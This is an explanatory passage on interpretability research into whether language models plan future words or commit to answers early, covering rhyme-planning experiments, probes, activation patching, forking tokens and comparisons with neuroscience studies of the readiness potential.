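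The researchers also made the 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning. For 67 per cent of questions in the main test, its immediate answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. The figures were 56 and 64 per cent for two sets of questions from a different news source. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points in the main test. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 per cent of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72 per cent of the time.

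Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". But a match with the most common answer doesn't mean each run was settled in advance. In the smaller version, the most common answer accounted for 66 per cent of runs at the lowest temperature and only about 30 per cent at a temperature of 1.6. They describe the immediate response as a spread over several candidates, not a single commitment. Reasoning usually made the leading candidate more probable, as one would expect if the model began with a leaning.

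The researchers measured this spread first and used it to decide which questions needed reasoning. This cut token use by 30 to 47 per cent without reducing accuracy.

Probes can also reveal influences that don't appear in the reasoning text. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt and compared the forecasts before and after. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of these the reasoning text changed no more than it normally does between runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5 per cent of those 107.

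## Do language models aim at a particular future word?

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often has candidate rhyme words active before it starts a line of verse, and changing those candidates can change the whole line. Most open models that researchers have tested seem to determine the rhyme later, using the previous line when the rhyme is due. Many other reports of planning rely on probes that can predict later words. These reports are weaker evidence, because words in ordinary text predict one another whether or not a model plans.

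### What planning adds to prediction

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that being able to read a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. If a model has written 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, a probe could probably predict several of the numbers still to come, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them because each number follows from the one before. They set two conditions. In forward planning, an internal state represents a particular later word or concept and causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same state also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

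Forward planning is close to intent in the functional sense. The second condition matters because a state can determine how a sentence ends without affecting the words before the ending. When a model completes "The capital of Texas", a representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

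Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to plan only as far as the word after next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it will follow it with "accountant". Qwen3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a" in such sentences. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

To find out why, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into features, patterns of activity that each ideally correspond to one concept. They found features for the coming noun that were active before the article. Switching these features off made the models less likely to write "an" where they had correctly done so, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had failed to write it. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

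Another task shows that a model can fail to use a word it is able to work out in time to choose an earlier one. The prompt described a group of animals, some of which left, and ended with "Now there". When one dog remained, small models wrote "are" and then, correctly, "1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result did not affect their choice of verb.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming verse allows a test over a longer distance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

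Researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace why a language model ended the second line of a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The trace led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features representing the rhyming sound at the end of the first line activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then helped produce the last word of that line.

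The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. The researchers traced the word "like" and found that these features had activated features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write towards "habit" instead. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the result, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected a feature for "green" from a different poem while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". They tried this at one token at a time, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. In a poem about moonlight, the original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". It became "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with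 "green" and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit".

These results are good evidence of both forward and backward planning in those poems. After a word was injected, the model usually wrote a line in which it made sense, rather than just adding it to the end of an unchanged line. This shows that the model can follow a plan supplied from outside. The effect of suppressing "rabbit" shows that it was already using a plan of its own.

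The evidence that the model had committed to "rabbit" is weaker, and in this case its internal state looks more like a shortlist than a final decision. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, and the model did not write "habit". These features were also active only at the newline, although later tokens could still draw on them through attention.

It is also uncertain how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features. The researchers present their examples as successes and say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

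### Looking for the plan in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the transcoder are proprietary, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest models of all three families, a probe at the newline did better than one at the first token of the second line, so the newline held extra information about the rhyme.

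They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. If the newline holds the plan, copying its activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run should make the second line rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied activations from all layers at once, either at the newline or at the last word of the first line.

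| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the newline for the rhyme. The others took it from the last word of the first line, even though probes could decode the rhyme at the newline in some of them. Replacing the activations at that last word with ones from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme, so disruption alone does not explain the effect there.

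In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the newline partway through the layers. When Ma and Rui copied one layer at a time, copying at the last word affected the rhyme until about layer 30. After that, copying at the newline did, and the share of switched rhymes peaked at 63 per cent. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the true peak could plausibly be between 48 and 78 per cent. Five attention heads seem to move most of the information. Inserting what those heads would have passed on from the other rhyme word switched 57 per cent of the rhymes, while the same test with randomly chosen heads switched none.

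Even this result doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B represented a particular word at the newline, because the researchers counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. The newline could have encoded only the need to rhyme with "fear", with the choice between "appear" and "near" made later. Lindsey and colleagues found features for specific words, which is stronger evidence that a model aims at a particular word.

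In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Anthropic experiment more directly, using transcoders on four models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a rhyme word at the newline and let the models write the next line, they used the word immediately. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word began 703 of 720 lines, but the end rhyme did not change to match it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" kept the poem's original rhyme.

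An injection might fail because the researcher chose the wrong features. Jacopin therefore also replaced the newline's entire state in Gemma 2 2B with the state from a poem that was identical except for the word that set the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected a switch in as few as 1.4 per cent of lines. The two newline states were measurably different, so the newline carried some information about the word that set the rhyme, but the model did not use it for the rhyme.

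His controls also show why finding that an intervention works at only one position isn't enough to show planning. In his main tests, that position was nearly always the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word. Randomly chosen features also tended to have their strongest effect there, because activity at that point feeds straight into the next word. The Anthropic result is more informative because the effective position came several words before the rhyme.

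Jacopin says his findings limit the original result rather than refute it. That seems right, since his models were much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku is thought to be. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline worked well in Gemma 2 9B, while Ma and Rui found no effect there in the larger Gemma-3-12B or in Llama-3.1-70B.

### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

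A model can plan a rhyme without storing the plan at the newline. The important question is whether the upcoming rhyme influences the words before it, and two studies of open models reached different conclusions.

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models complete couplets. The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line. This brings over the rhyming sound, which influences the last word. When the researchers switched on these features too soon, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens early.

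The researchers next suppressed the original rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted a different one. The larger models ended their lines with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of up to 60 per cent, which meets the researchers' definition of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered lines and the original lines, then let the model finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme in either case, so although the earlier steering had changed the middle of the line, those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

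Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found backward planning in all of them. To test for it, they removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second. For example, a model had to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without seeing the earlier line, which ended in "brick". If the words of the second line were chosen to lead to the rhyme, the model should choose a word such as "trick" more often than chance. Every model exceeded the chance rate, which they estimated from how often rhymes from other groups appeared.

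They also steered the models towards a different rhyme at a single token in the first line. They then removed the first line and cut off the last word of the steered lines that followed. The models supplied the new rhyme about as often as they supplied the original rhyme for unsteered lines, so the steering had also affected the words leading up to the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it produced the last word. This steering pushed the model towards the new rhyme, so it could hide a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed every influence towards that rhyme besides the earlier words.

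But their test may also detect a shared topic. Lines that end in "night" often mention the moon or the dark, and a second line on the same topic could make "night" or "light" likely even if the model has not planned a rhyme. Comparing with other rhyme groups does not rule this out. The steering result is harder to explain this way, although the steering vector came from averages over lines with each rhyme and may have encoded some of their typical topics.

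How far ahead the model prepares also matters. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but made a significant difference only at certain points, usually near its end. One steered line ended with "sun and rain" instead of "every trick", so the preparation covered a short phrase.

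Hanna and Ameisen found signs of something similar in their larger models. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the". When they used features like this to steer the models in simple stories, the models sometimes produced phrases that fit the target word, such as "a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of outputs were coherent, contained the target word and adapted the earlier words to suit it. These open models are therefore better described as planning a few words ahead than as planning a whole line.

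### Useful later, or computed for later?

Researchers had found traces of future words in language models well before the work on rhymes. In 2023 Pal and colleagues showed in *Future Lens* that they could often decode tokens beyond the next one from a model's activations at a single position. As Hanna and Ameisen point out, Pal and colleagues did not call this planning.

Wu, Morris and Levine proposed two explanations for such traces in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something at the current position because it will be useful later. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the features a model needs for the next token also help with later ones. For instance, after "The dogs in the park", a model needs to represent the subject as plural to produce "were". The same information also makes a later "they" more likely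 than "it", so a probe could use it to predict "they" even if the model had computed nothing specifically for that word.

One test of this changed how models learn. Normally, an error in predicting a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions, because the prediction used their results. This can teach a model to prepare information in advance, which is called pre-caching. Myopic training blocks these adjustments, so each position learns only to predict its own next token. If ordinary models do much better than myopic ones, pre-caching must be valuable.

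In small models such as GPT-2, the results suggested little pre-caching on ordinary text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. The researchers also designed an artificial task that a model could solve only by pre-caching, which shows what pre-caching would look like when it is needed.

Pre-caching is a weaker claim than planning. A model that copies the sound of "grab it" to the newline for later use has prepared information, but it has not necessarily chosen a word. Myopic training measures how much a model gains from preparation across a large body of text, so it could easily miss a mechanism that the model uses only in verse.

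More recent work on Gemma 2 supports the breadcrumbs explanation for ordinary text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) scored features by how much they appeared to be pre-cached, then trained linear predictors to read tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which features they relied on. The predictors relied less on pre-cached features than on features directly useful for the next token, the opposite of what we would expect if pre-caching explained the ability to read future tokens. This is a general tendency across many features, so a few could still represent planned words.

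How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before it starts to write carries about each token that follows. When the text followed an artificial grammar, most of this information concerned the first few tokens. In a path-finding task, it remained comparatively high for later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token. This makes sense because the grammar mostly constrains neighbouring tokens, whereas a path has to reach a destination.

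### When the text predicts itself

The breadcrumbs explanation is about what a model computes. An even simpler possibility is that a probe succeeds because of regularities in the text. Neuroscientists have run into the same problem when looking for predictions in the brain.

In these experiments, people listen to natural speech. Researchers represent each word as a vector and test whether that vector can predict brain activity recorded before the word begins. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes two results that others had taken as signs that the brain predicts the next word. The vector does predict the earlier activity, and the strength of this effect depends on how predictable the word is.

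Both results could occur in a brain that makes no predictions. "Butter" often follows "peanut", so the vectors for the two words are correlated. A researcher who uses "butter" to predict the brain's earlier activity will have some success, because the listener has probably just heard "peanut" and the brain was responding to it. The effect should also be stronger for predictable words, since they are the most closely tied to the words before them. The journal *eLife* judged that Schönmann and colleagues provided convincing evidence that representations of neighbouring words are correlated in natural language. Brains may still predict words, but these two results do not establish that they do.

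A probe for future tokens can go wrong in the same way. Suppose "butter" follows "peanut" in 60 of 100 cases. A probe that has learned only to recognise "peanut" and predict "butter" will be right 60 times. If the best probe of the model's activations is right 63 times, recognising "peanut" could explain nearly all of its success, whether or not the model expects or intends to produce "butter".

A fair comparison for a probe is therefore a predictor that reads the same preceding words but not the model's activations. Overall word frequency is a less strict baseline. A probe that beats it has learned more than to guess "the", but may have learned only which words tend to follow one another.

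Ma and Rui tested probes on general text against a baseline of word frequencies. The probes did worse the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they were no better than the baseline in any of the three models. In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average, and probes at the newline predicted it far better. Ma and Rui conclude that models form special representations when the structure of a text requires it.

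This comparison rules out a general ability to read eight tokens ahead, but couplets also contain a much stronger dependency than ordinary prose. Anyone who sees a first line ending in "fright" can guess that the second will end in "night" or "light" without knowing anything about the model. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline may passively collect information from the rhyme word, which it can attend to directly. Their patching results suggest that this happens in most of the models, because the rhyme was readable at the newline but changing it there had no effect.

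Beating even the stricter baseline shows only that a probe found more than simple word associations. The text determines a model's activations, so a sufficiently powerful predictor that read only the text would match any probe.

### Planning a whole response

Some researchers have made a broader claim about planning. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), by Dong and colleagues, reports that probes of a model's activations on the prompt can predict properties of the entire response to come. These fall into three groups:

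- structure, such as the length of the response or the number of reasoning steps
- content, such as which character will appear in a story or which multiple-choice answer the model will give
- behaviour, such as how confident the answer will be and whether it will be factually consistent

Dong and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt. But many of these properties may follow from the prompt itself, as may the yes-or-no answers that probes can read before a model starts to reason. For example, writing a proof usually takes more steps than naming a capital city.

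Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of the content tests and added an intervention. They gave models the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked for a next sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases that used one of the four most common animals, usually at least 600 cases, and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which animal would appear. For Llama-3 8B, one of the models in the original study, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first, where 1 is a perfect score. This was similar to the original result. Probes for several of the Qwen3 models scored considerably lower.

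The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the plan was stored there, the new animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model, and in most cases the original animal did not change. The intervention worked somewhat better in Llama-3 8B than in the others.

This is good evidence that the information the probes found did not control the choice from that position. It doesn't rule out a plan spread over several tokens, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same and the model could still attend to it. But Hanna and Ameisen also saw little in the text that prepared for the animal. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, and those adjectives would suit many other animals. The model's initial leaning toward some animals may be enough to explain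 the probes' success, since a story set on a farm makes a hen more likely than a shark.

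## Can the outcome still change once the buildup has begun?

The outcome can still change, but how often it does depends on the task. When a small reasoning model already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, 96 per cent of new continuations from the same point ended with that answer. When another model had to choose its next move on a grid, the move it would have made if stopped early changed about six times before settling. People can cancel a movement until about 0.2 seconds before it starts, well after the readiness potential begins, but that doesn't mean the decision was still open.

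### When one token changes the answer

Researchers can find out whether an answer is still open by restarting the model from each point in its response. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, using 30 prompts from each. The model first wrote one response, always taking the most probable token. At every position, the researchers tried each token with a probability of at least 5 per cent and let the model finish the text 30 times. This gives an estimate of the final-answer forecast at each position:

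forecast = sum over possible next tokens of (probability of the token × share of its continuations that end in the answer)

A token is a forking token if replacing it with another likely token would lead to a very different outcome. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". The forecast then collapsed to Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. If the model had written "Robin" instead, most continuations would have ended differently. Under ordinary sampling, the model would resemble the network that tosses a single coin halfway through and keeps the result.

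Some forks were at much less obvious places. In a word problem about electricity, the most likely answer switched between 3,528 and 504 dollars depending on whether the model opened a bracket. Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one sudden change in 27 to 43 per cent of the mathematics and question-answering prompts. They detected one in 63 per cent of the prompts that asked the model to join the last letters of four names, and in none of the questions about coin flips. In most responses without a sudden change, one answer was clearly the most likely throughout.

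Thirty continuations give only a noisy forecast. The researchers also weighted each continuation by its probability, which may count probable texts too heavily, because sampling already favours them. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with much more sampling, the forecast becomes smooth at almost every position and changes sharply only at the forks, sometimes within a single token.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, investigated whether a model's activations also represent the alternatives. They found that a reasoning model was easier to steer at tokens where it was more uncertain. This suggests that the outcome was still open at those tokens, but it is weaker evidence that the activations represented the alternatives, because the running-sum network described earlier behaves the same way and stores only one number. Subtracting 4 at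 step 50 lowers that network's chance of a positive output from 50 to 29 per cent if the sum is 0, but only from 99.8 to 98.8 per cent if the sum is 20. Zur and colleagues could also predict from the activations how the model's possible continuations would divide between answers, which is more direct evidence that the activations carry information about the alternatives.

### Drift and surprise

The stop-now answer is the answer the model would give if someone cut it off mid-run. Zhou and colleagues worked out how the chance that this answer is correct, which they call the "commitment", relates to the chance that the final answer will be correct, which they call the "verdict". Their "commitment" doesn't mean that the outcome has stopped changing, so it is clearer to call the first stop-now accuracy, *S*, and the second the final forecast, *F*.

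Suppose a model is checking whether 221 is prime and is about to divide it by 13. If it had to answer now, it would correctly say "not prime" with a probability of 0.4. In 90 per cent of continuations, it divides correctly and gives the right answer. In the other 10 per cent, it makes a mistake and gives the wrong answer.

| Quantity | Now | After a correct division (90%) | After a mistake (10%) | Average change |
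|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-now accuracy, *S* | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Final forecast, *F* | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The drift of *S* is its average change, given everything so far, and the surprise is the rest of the change. *S* rises by 0.6 or falls by 0.4, so with a drift of 0.5 the surprise is +0.1 or −0.9, which averages zero over the continuations. *F*, like any exact forecast, has no drift, because it already reflects that the division will probably succeed.

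When a run ends, the stop-now answer is the final answer, so *S* and *F* must be equal. Surprises average zero, so only drift can close the gap between them on average:

*S* − *F* = −(expected sum of the drift still to come)

This gap is also the accuracy gained by stopping. In the example it is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so stopping now would make a correct answer much less likely. Zhou and colleagues also describe two runs that both have a final forecast of 0.5, but stop-now accuracies of 0.75 and 0.25, so stopping would raise accuracy in the first run and lower it in the second. A probe that predicts only whether the final answer will be correct therefore can't determine when to stop, however accurate it is.

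When a language model reasons without outside input, only the random sampling of tokens can cause departures from an exact forecast, because the text determines everything else. Drift is the average improvement or deterioration expected over those random draws. A steady rise in stop-now accuracy can therefore be ordinary progress through a calculation, even though the model samples every token at random.

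### Does more reasoning lose a correct answer?

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics. They used the 379 points described earlier, where the model answered correctly if stopped, and generated four new continuations from each. On average, continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 points, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. At 13 points, at least two did not, including 3 points where none did.

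Even when four continuations from a single point match, the chance of a different ending could still be as high as 53 per cent. Most of the 1,516 continuations kept the correct answer. These results don't show that reasoning is harmful in general, because every point started with a correct answer and continuing could only preserve or lose it.

The losses were concentrated at a few points. New continuations from the 12 points where the original run later lost its correct answer kept that answer only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent elsewhere. Bad luck in the original runs doesn't explain this gap, because new continuations from those points should then have done about as well as the others. The outcome seems to have still been open at these points, even though stopping there would have given the correct answer.

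Some of the stability elsewhere may come from the model solving the problem again rather than from any commitment to its earlier answer. When it started from scratch on the three harder levels of problem, it still finished with the correct answer in 76 per cent of runs.

The small losses also limit how much stopping early could improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at its best checkpoint, which requires knowing the correct answers, would raise accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter version. None of the practical rules they tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

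### Runs that finish early

Reports that accuracy falls with longer reasoning don't necessarily contradict this result, because they often average only over runs that are still going. Runs that finish early tend to be on easier problems, so these averages can be misleading.

Zhou and colleagues divide the change in accuracy between two checkpoints into two parts. The first is the change within the runs still going at the later checkpoint. The second is the change caused by other runs finishing and leaving the average. In the earlier example of four runs, two of which finished early, the first part is 0 and the second is −25 points. The table gives the results between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

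| Model | Change in accuracy among runs still going | Part within runs | Part due to runs finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 7 billion | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek distilled Llama, 8 billion | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In each model, the answers in unfinished runs were improving. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern when Zhou and colleagues let it write up to 16,384 tokens, but the improvement within those runs (7.9 points) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The same problem could affect any buildup averaged over unfinished runs. A probe's reading might appear to weaken late in the reasoning only because the runs with the strongest readings had already ended.

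### A hint that changes the answer only briefly

In another test, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning at points where the model had a correct answer. One version said that there was an earlier error and that the answer was a specific wrong number. For most problems, the model had given that number in other runs. The other version said only that an earlier step was wrong and that the model should redo the solution.

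| Inserted text | Points tested | Correct if stopped at once | Correct if allowed to continue | Correct if continued without the insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific wrong answer | 90 | 32.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| A general doubt | 96 | 91.7% | 95.8% | 94.8% |

When stopped right after the specific hint, the model gave the suggested wrong answer 64 per cent of the time, but when it continued, it ended with that answer in only 5 per cent of runs. A researcher who looked only at the answers from stopping early would have recorded a change of mind that hardly affected the final answers.

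A stop-now answer may therefore just be the answer that the latest text makes most likely. The hint is an extreme case, because it puts a wrong number directly before a request for the answer, but another check also suggests that the request itself creates some stop-now answers. Zhou and colleagues cut off 160 stretches of reasoning and marked them as finished, but left out the words that normally introduce the answer. In 69 per cent of cases, the model gave no final answer within the next 220 tokens. When the model did give one, its answer matched the one obtained with the usual wording 82 per cent of the time.

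Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually hold an intent before they speak, while language models decide as they go. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but accidentally says "hole", is unlikely to change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. They allow that a hidden chain of thought might change this. The DeepSeek model's recovery from the hint is relevant here, because it usually discarded the wrong number when it had room to reason. It didn't need a stored intent to do so, since it could work from the earlier steps in the text and reach the same answer again.

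### Six changes before a move

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the same kind of switching in a model that had to act. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a text map of a nine-by-nine grid, in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned before choosing each move (left, right, up or down). At up to 80 points in each piece of reasoning, the researchers measured the probabilities it would give the four moves if it had to choose immediately.

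The study defines commitment in hindsight, as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes again. Across 1,276 decisions, the preference switched 6.0 times on average before settling, and the median settling point was 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. This median was 32 per cent in the shortest quarter of the reasoning texts and 60 per cent in the longest quarter.

The running-sum network also typically makes its last switch about halfway through, so the overall median is not evidence of an early decision. But in that network the last switch typically comes about halfway through regardless of the number of steps, so the difference between short and long texts suggests something more than a simple random walk. Perhaps the model writes more when a choice is difficult, and a difficult choice also stays open for more of the reasoning.

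Even after the model had given its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preferred move still changed at least once in 8.9 per cent of cases. Someone watching the model live would see such changes more often, because this figure leaves out moves that the model strongly favoured and then abandoned for good.

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model separate questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Among 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether these answers were correct. The switches therefore rarely came from correcting a mistake about the current position. They may have come from working out a route or from chance word choices. Telling these apart would require generating new continuations from the same points.

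Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, then made the model choose a move immediately. The added text strongly influenced that choice. The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move beforehand | Preference switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
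| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases. The preference was harder to change when the model was more confident, much as Zur and colleagues found with steering. But the researchers measured the preference immediately, and the hint experiment shows that a model may return to its original answer if it keeps reasoning.

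Changing the activations had much less effect than changing the text. Okcu and colleagues could estimate how decided the model was from its activations at roughly the last dozen reasoning tokens, and these estimates were somewhat better than those based on the length of the reasoning alone. Yet steering those activations towards a chosen move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole state at those tokens with the state from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases. Even this replacement usually failed, probably because the model could still attend to all the earlier reasoning.

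### When people can no longer stop

Experimenters can't restart a person from the same brain state, but they can signal the person to stop. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues that is the source of the usual figure for how late people can cancel a movement. After a green light, people waited about two seconds and then pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light told them to stop. At first the red light came on at random times, and the researchers used EEG from this phase to train a computer to detect readiness potentials. The computer's predictions then triggered the red light.

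People could cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which describes these results, cautions that this point of no return probably varies from trial to trial. It may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether it has passed. Matsuhashi and Hallett had earlier put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds, according to *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time*. The same paper warns that a signal may itself disturb the process that leads to a movement, for example by speeding up the brain activity that precedes it.

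Both figures refer to when the signal arrives. A person needs time to notice a signal and react, so the last useful signal comes before the last moment at which the body can still halt. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports on movements that people made in response to an instruction and sometimes had to stop. Muscles can become active even when the person successfully stops, and a visible movement follows only if the muscle activity passes a certain level. The study found a corresponding threshold in the force that people applied to sensors. This is a real threshold for movement, but it comes at the very end of the process and does little to explain how the earlier buildup began.

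The stop-signal results rule out the idea that the readiness potential marks the start of an irreversible command. They don't rule out an early decision, because commitment concerns what happens if nothing interferes. Someone might decide to move a second in advance, be certain to move if left alone, and still stop when a red light appears. Similarly, an experimenter can flip the switch network's stored output long after the network has settled. Libet's students reported urges that they let pass without any stop signal, which is closer to evidence that the outcome was still open, though it depends on their own reports.

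The hint experiment shows nearly the opposite pattern, since the interference changed the model's immediate answer but seldom its final one. Because people may still change their minds late in the buildup, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* advises against letting a device carry out any critical action as soon as it detects a readiness potential. The device would act slightly sooner, but the person would lose the chance to reconsider.
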